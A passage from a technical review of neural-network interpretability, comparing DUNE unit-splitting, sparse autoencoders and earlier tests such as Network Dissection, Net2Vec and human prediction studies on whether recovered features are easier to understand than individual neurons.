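| Original units | 6 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.74% | 100% |
| Batch top-k SAE | 1 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 2 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.69% | 84.0% |
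| Matryoshka SAE | 3 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 86.67% | 84.4% |
| DUNE | 4 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.74% | 100% |
| Archetypal SAE | 5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.66% | 73.9% |

DUNE again had the highest C-Score, but three SAEs scored higher with the judges. On SIM@1 it was barely better than the untouched units, which suggests that its subunits look coherent at their highest activations but are no easier to predict across the full activation range. Its exactness also gave it little advantage in overall accuracy, since no SAE lowered accuracy by as much as 0.1 points.

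For a convolutional network, the case for DUNE over an SAE is therefore weak if the aim is a readable description of the layer, but stronger if the aim is to explain a particular unit without an approximation. Bağcı and colleagues did not run DUNE on ResNet-50 or score it against the methods of O'Mahony, Dreyer or Hesse and their colleagues, so it is unknown which of the four methods splits a given unit best.

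The transformer results varied too. DUNE had the highest C-Score in all eight further settings, which included ConvNeXtV2, but the judges placed it first in only four. On a layer of a small language model, several SAEs did better than DUNE on three of four interpretability measures.

#### Repeated runs and editing

Repeating DUNE three times on the same DINOv2 data gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for archetypal SAEs and 81% for ordinary top-k SAEs. But the SAEs started from different random weights each time, whereas DUNE has no random start and its runs differed only by small numerical variations on the GPU. Repeating DUNE with different images would better test whether it finds the same subunits.

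Bağcı and colleagues also used subunits to remove objects from the captions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can describe images. They identified the subunits that pushed the model towards answering "yes" when asked whether an object was present, then set them to zero. DUNE worked best when they switched off every such subunit, however small its effect. This removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The best setting for any of the four SAEs they tried removed 53% and kept 60%, and the best for the original units removed 55% and kept 41%. The results show that DUNE is useful for editing, but they provide little evidence about whether a single subunit stands for a single object.

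### Limits of splitting a unit

O'Mahony et al. and Dreyer et al. used only the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit. Their methods would miss the dog-like animals that weakly activate ResNet-50's snow unit, although Oikarinen and Weng found that such weaker activations account for most of a unit's total effect. DUNE uses a much wider range of activations, taking the top 400,000 of about 2.6 million sampled positions (roughly 16%) in its main experiment, but it still divides the weights according to those positions and applies the same division to the rest.

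Negative subunit values are hard to interpret. In the example with a bias, subunit 2 was −0.5 for a patch that did not contain its concept. In a real layer, one subunit could be 10 and another −10 while the unit stays at zero. A researcher who looked only at the first subunit would conclude that the network had detected something, although the unit passed only a zero to the next layer. SAE latents avoid this problem because they are non-negative and mostly zero.

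These methods split each unit independently, so the same concept can appear in many units. Splitting the dog units that carry InceptionV1's car signal would probably give a car subunit in each, without showing that these subunits are parts of one car feature. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing strongly correlated subunits, but the remaining ones would no longer add up to the original units. A dictionary for the whole layer can represent the car with one atom, and it can also find a feature spread thinly over many units.

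Bağcı and colleagues limited DUNE to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In mixed4e of InceptionV1, this excludes the outputs of the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, which are more than half of the 832 units. DUNE could still split 4e:55, the best-known polysemantic unit, because it is one of the first 256 units, which belong to the 1×1 branch. Splitting it would give new evidence on whether its cat faces, cat legs and car fronts come from different units of mixed4d. A 3×3 filter also computes a weighted sum, over nine positions instead of one, so nothing obvious prevents extending DUNE to the other branches.

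Mixing already present upstream is harder to deal with. In the four-weight example, upstream unit 4 was active for both patches, and DUNE could only give each subunit half of that unit's weight. If most upstream units were like that, the subunits would hardly differ. Hesse and colleagues found fairly distinct contributions for unit 1660, but only by selecting units for which the contributions were distinct.

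The shortcuts in ResNet-50 also make splitting harder, because each block adds a unit's earlier value to its new one. If the earlier value already responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, that part of the mixture arrives through a single connection, and dividing the weights of the last convolution cannot separate it. Tracing the contributions back through several layers might separate it, and Dreyer and colleagues propose clustering these longer circuits. This would take more computation and might produce more false splits, because a single concept could reach the unit by more routes. Gupta and Kumar suggest using their polysemanticity index to choose which units are worth this effort, although its weak null models make it a doubtful guide.

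## Are the recovered features easier to understand than neurons? Tests from 2013 to now

Splitting units or learning dictionaries is worth the effort only if the resulting features are easier to understand than the original units. The first tests, which predate most of these methods, compared units with random directions. The two best-known early tests seem to contradict each other.

### Random directions and rotated layers

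Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the images with the highest response w·a, using either weights that pick out a single unit or random weights. They tested a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

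Their evidence was a few rows of pictures, which they judged by eye without scores or independent raters. Handwritten digits are also an easy case. A network that separates ten digits gives similar activation vectors to all the 2s, so the images furthest along almost any direction will mostly show the same digit.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scores a layer by counting the different concepts its units detect. The method finds each unit's best match among 1,197 labelled concepts, using the same overlap score (IoU) that Mu and Andreas later used for their formulas. A unit counts as a detector if its best match has an IoU above 0.04.

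"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, replacing them with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The rotated layer r = Qa contains the same information as the original layer a, because the next layer can undo the rotation by computing Qᵀr. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

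Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a newer version of Places. The score dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers from scratch on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% on unrotated ones. So the later layers don't need the units to line up with concepts, even though ordinary training produces this alignment.

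The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since a unit can pass when only 4% of the combined area matches. But in the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people had already found interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

### How both results can be true

Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to cars, each with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes them. A cat can score up to 8 on this direction and a car up to 6, so every image that scores above 6 shows a cat. Someone who looked only at the top images would think the direction detects cats. But if cat and car images are equally common, 44% of the images that score above 3 show cars.

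Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few top images, while Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions across a dataset of more than 60,000 images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a case that resembles the toy example. After the rotation, the top images for the best head direction looked very consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

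The choice of measure therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. It may not explain all of it, because the two teams also used different networks and images, and neither scored a large set of directions with both measures.

Random directions are also a poor substitute for a learned dictionary. In a layer with 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with any given feature, so random directions are unlikely to find features that the units miss. The rotation test shows that units are much better than arbitrary directions, but not whether a method that searches for good directions can do better than the units.

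### Single filters and combinations learned from labels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to search for directions that matched concepts. They used the images from Network Dissection and, for most experiments, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they found the filter whose strong activations best matched the labelled regions. They then learned a weight for every filter in the layer, so that a weighted combination of the thresholded activations would mark the same regions. In a second task, they used the filters to predict only whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

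Fong and Vedaldi chose the filters and weights on one set of images and compared them on another. The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for most concepts:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination of filters scored up to four times as high as a single filter. Many of the exceptions came from a lack of data. Of the 133 concepts in conv5 that a single filter detected better, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, which is too few to fit weights for a whole layer.

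This result is almost guaranteed with enough data, because a single filter is a combination in which all the other weights are zero. The number of filters needed is more informative. When Fong and Vedaldi limited how many conv5 filters could be combined, performance at marking regions peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Performance at detecting concepts stopped improving by 50 filters for most categories. Information about a typical object is therefore spread over a small fraction of the layer's 256 filters.

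It is less clear that each combination is a feature of the network. Filter 66 in conv5 seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a concept with no label in the dataset. A classifier for sheep would have to combine this filter with others, perhaps for wool or grass, even if each filter had a single meaning. The labels show which concepts people find useful, and the network may divide images differently.

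The same problem affects the evidence that filters serve several concepts. In the region task, about 15% of conv1 filters were each the best available match for at least 20 concepts. But with 682 concepts and only 64 filters, the average filter had to be the best match for about 11, even if it matched them poorly.

Fong and Vedaldi also criticized showing only top-activating images. The best single filter for dogs had an IoU of zero on many dog images, often because none of its values passed the threshold. They proposed showing examples from each tenth of the score range. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combinations of filters marked sensible regions across most of that range, while the single filters did so only towards the top.

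### Predicting which image activates a unit

None of these scores directly measures what a person understands about a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the prediction task of Borowski and colleagues to 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

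Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units in larger networks are easier to understand. They might be, because a larger network has room for more features to have their own units, which reduces the need for superposition. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% whichever network the units came from. Most differences between networks were not significant. Scores were no higher for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet, and they were slightly lower for the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

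Network Dissection had ranked the networks differently, with ResNet first, GoogLeNet fourth and AlexNet last. It counts the concepts detected in a layer, which favors wide layers, while the prediction task averages over units. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, many more concepts had a detector, but accuracy hardly changed.

A score of 80% also doesn't mean that most units are monosemantic. If the nine reference images for a unit like 4e:55 include cats and cars, a participant can easily choose a new photograph of a cat over one that barely activates the unit. The participant would be right without identifying any single feature that the unit detects.

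The new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activation range, as in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with text. They first used photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does. Even this change lowered performance sharply, and the units that people understood best in the easy task were not always well understood in the harder ones.

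Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the new photographs in the harder task might activate the unit for a different reason, which would make the task unfair. They thought this unlikely because the activation values formed a single smooth peak. But a smooth distribution can contain different kinds of image, as may happen with ResNet-50's snow unit, which responds more weakly to dog-like animals. The drop in performance could therefore come partly from polysemantic units that respond to other things at lower activations.

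They also tested whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relation. This matters for dictionary methods because they often use sparsity as a stand-in for how easy a feature is to understand, although the result for units may not apply to learned atoms.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing dictionaries with eight atoms per unit would cost about $200,000.

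### People tested on units and dictionaries

A fair comparison has to use the same test for single units and dictionary atoms. Most human studies of dictionaries, including the one for CRAFT, had no group that saw single units. Colin and colleagues (2024) did compare the two, and reported that people found features from a sparse dictionary easier to interpret than single units, especially in the deepest layers. This is more direct evidence for dictionaries than any of the tests with random directions.

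DUNE's comparison on ConvNeXtV2 also ranked the original units as the hardest to understand, but it used models that accept images as judges instead of people.

### Replacing people with an image-similarity score

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the comparison. They scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most, as measured by LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by the activations they cause in another trained network and adjusts the result to match human judgements.

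Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against the data from Zimmermann and colleagues by using it to choose between the photographs in the same pairs. It predicted people's choices in the early layers of ResNet-50 with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its predictions were less accurate in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues focused on an early layer with 256 units in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

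With 128, 256 or 512 clusters, k-means found directions that scored higher than the neurons. It also did better than PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. K-means scored −0.0159 on average and the best autoencoder scored −0.0188, on a scale with no natural unit.

Klindt and colleagues then simulated the prediction task with less extreme images. The k-means directions still outperformed the units at every level of difficulty. Their advantage was largest when the program matched images by colour and smallest when it matched them by class.

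These results favour directions other than single units, but the score has several weaknesses. Klindt and colleagues checked it against human data only for single units, because no one had collected such data for other directions. They then applied it to a network trained on much smaller photographs. They also chose an early layer, so they left out most of the well-known polysemantic units, which come from later layers.

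The success of k-means is also a reason for caution, because a method can score well on readability without separating the features that a layer combines. K-means cannot split a patch into several features, but it groups images with similar activation vectors. Such images tend to look alike, so the top images for a cluster's direction should be similar almost by design.

Klindt and colleagues also found that features recovered by k-means were easier to understand than individual units in untrained networks. Random filters respond similarly to similar images, so clusters can look coherent before the network has learned anything. Being easier to understand is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that training has put features into superposition.

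They also added pairs of units together. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the better of the two units, but some were easier, including some whose units were uncorrelated. Units that already scored well gained the least from being paired.

### Scores that untrained dictionaries can pass

If a score doesn't differ between trained and untrained dictionaries, it probably doesn't measure what the network has learned. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked several common SAE scores by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

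A popular score for how similar a latent's activating images are to each other barely differed between the three conditions. Another score, for whether images close together in the original network stay close together in the code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models.

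Some similarity scores do not fail in this way. DUNE's C-Score, for example, was far higher than the score for randomly divided weights. A score needs this kind of comparison with a random baseline before it can support a claim about readability.

#### Matching latents to annotations

Klotz and colleagues proposed comparing latents with concepts that people had annotated, such as the colours and patterns of birds or the objects in a scene. For each concept, they treated a latent as "on" whenever it was above zero and computed

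F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

They also let a group of up to three latents stand for a concept, counting the group as on if any latent in it was on. This helps when an SAE splits "dog" into one latent for terriers and another for spaniels. It doesn't help with a concept such as "striped belly" if one latent responds to all stripes and another to all bellies, because both would need to be on at once.

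A latent might match a concept only because the two tend to occur in the same images. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differed in one respect. In one pair, a bird's plain breast became spotted, and in another, an umbrella disappeared from a street scene. They checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Trained SAEs responded in the right direction on average, while the untrained SAE and the random activations scored close to zero.

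Larger dictionaries did not always do better. For top-k SAEs trained on birds, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some latents in the larger dictionaries therefore seem to match an attribute without depending on it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

The match also improved with size in untrained SAEs, because there were more latents to choose from. An SAE usually has several times as many latents as the layer has units, so any comparison between the best latent and the best unit favors the SAE. A fair test would give the units the same advantage, for example by adding random directions until both sides have the same number of candidates.

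Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs on two vision transformers. Their main comparison did not include single units, but they compared the SAEs with classifiers that were trained on the original embeddings and work much like the combinations in *Net2Vec*. The SAEs scored well below these classifiers, so much of the information about the annotated concepts was present in the embeddings but not in small groups of latents.

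#### Explanations written by a language model

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from research on language models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model then reads the captions from five of the images that most activate a latent, along with the latent's activation at each patch, and writes an explanation of the latent. The same language model or another one uses the explanation to predict the latent's activations in ten more images, five top-activating and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

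Unlike similarity scores, this tests whether an explanation leads to correct predictions. But the language model is given only captions, so it could easily miss a latent for curves at a particular angle. The random images are also easy to tell apart from the top ones, much as in the easy version of the human task.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score in a user study, then compared it with standard SAE measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and image similarity. These measures did not correlate with the new score or with each other. The models were again vision transformers, but the result suggests that whether one dictionary is "more interpretable" than another can depend on the choice of score.

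### Optimized images as evidence

Many of the most striking examples of clean latents and subunits are optimized images, so the reliability of feature visualization matters for this comparison. In experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, optimized images helped people less than photographs did in every network tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes produced more useful optimized images than an ordinary ResNet-50 did, but photographs were still much better. When the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extreme, people who had seen optimized images did little better than chance.

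Geirhos and colleagues showed that adding a circuit to a network can make a unit's optimized images show anything. The same procedure produces the images for dictionary atoms and concept vectors, so they share this weakness. A clear image for an atom is therefore a reason to investigate the atom further, ideally with photographs from across its activation range.

The comparison may also favor atoms, for the same reason that activation atlas icons have an advantage over images of single units. An atom's target usually includes many units that are active together in real photographs, so it may produce a more natural picture even if the atom is no closer to a feature the network uses.

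### Exactness, fitting and connections

Readability is only one consideration when choosing between neurons and dictionary features. A trained network's neurons capture its activations completely and need no additional training, whereas a dictionary has to be trained, reconstructs the activations with some error, and can change with its random initialization.

Units also have known connections. For a unit with weights w in the next layer, the input from a layer a is w·a. If a dictionary describes that layer as a = Σ zᵢdᵢ + r, where r is the reconstruction error, then

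w·a = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·r

Atom i connects to the unit with a fixed strength, w·dᵢ, which a researcher can calculate directly. The last term is an input that no atom explains, and it can matter even if r is small, because w may be large in the direction of r.

Connecting two dictionaries is harder because the second dictionary decomposes the next layer's activations after each unit has applied a ReLU. An atom's effect on a later atom therefore depends on which units are active for the image. Researchers can measure this effect on particular images, but they can't read the connection from a single weight, as they can for two units.

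Connections between polysemantic units can be hard to interpret even when they are known. A list of a layer's units can also leave out features that the layer represents, such as the curve detectors that Gorton found in mixed3b.
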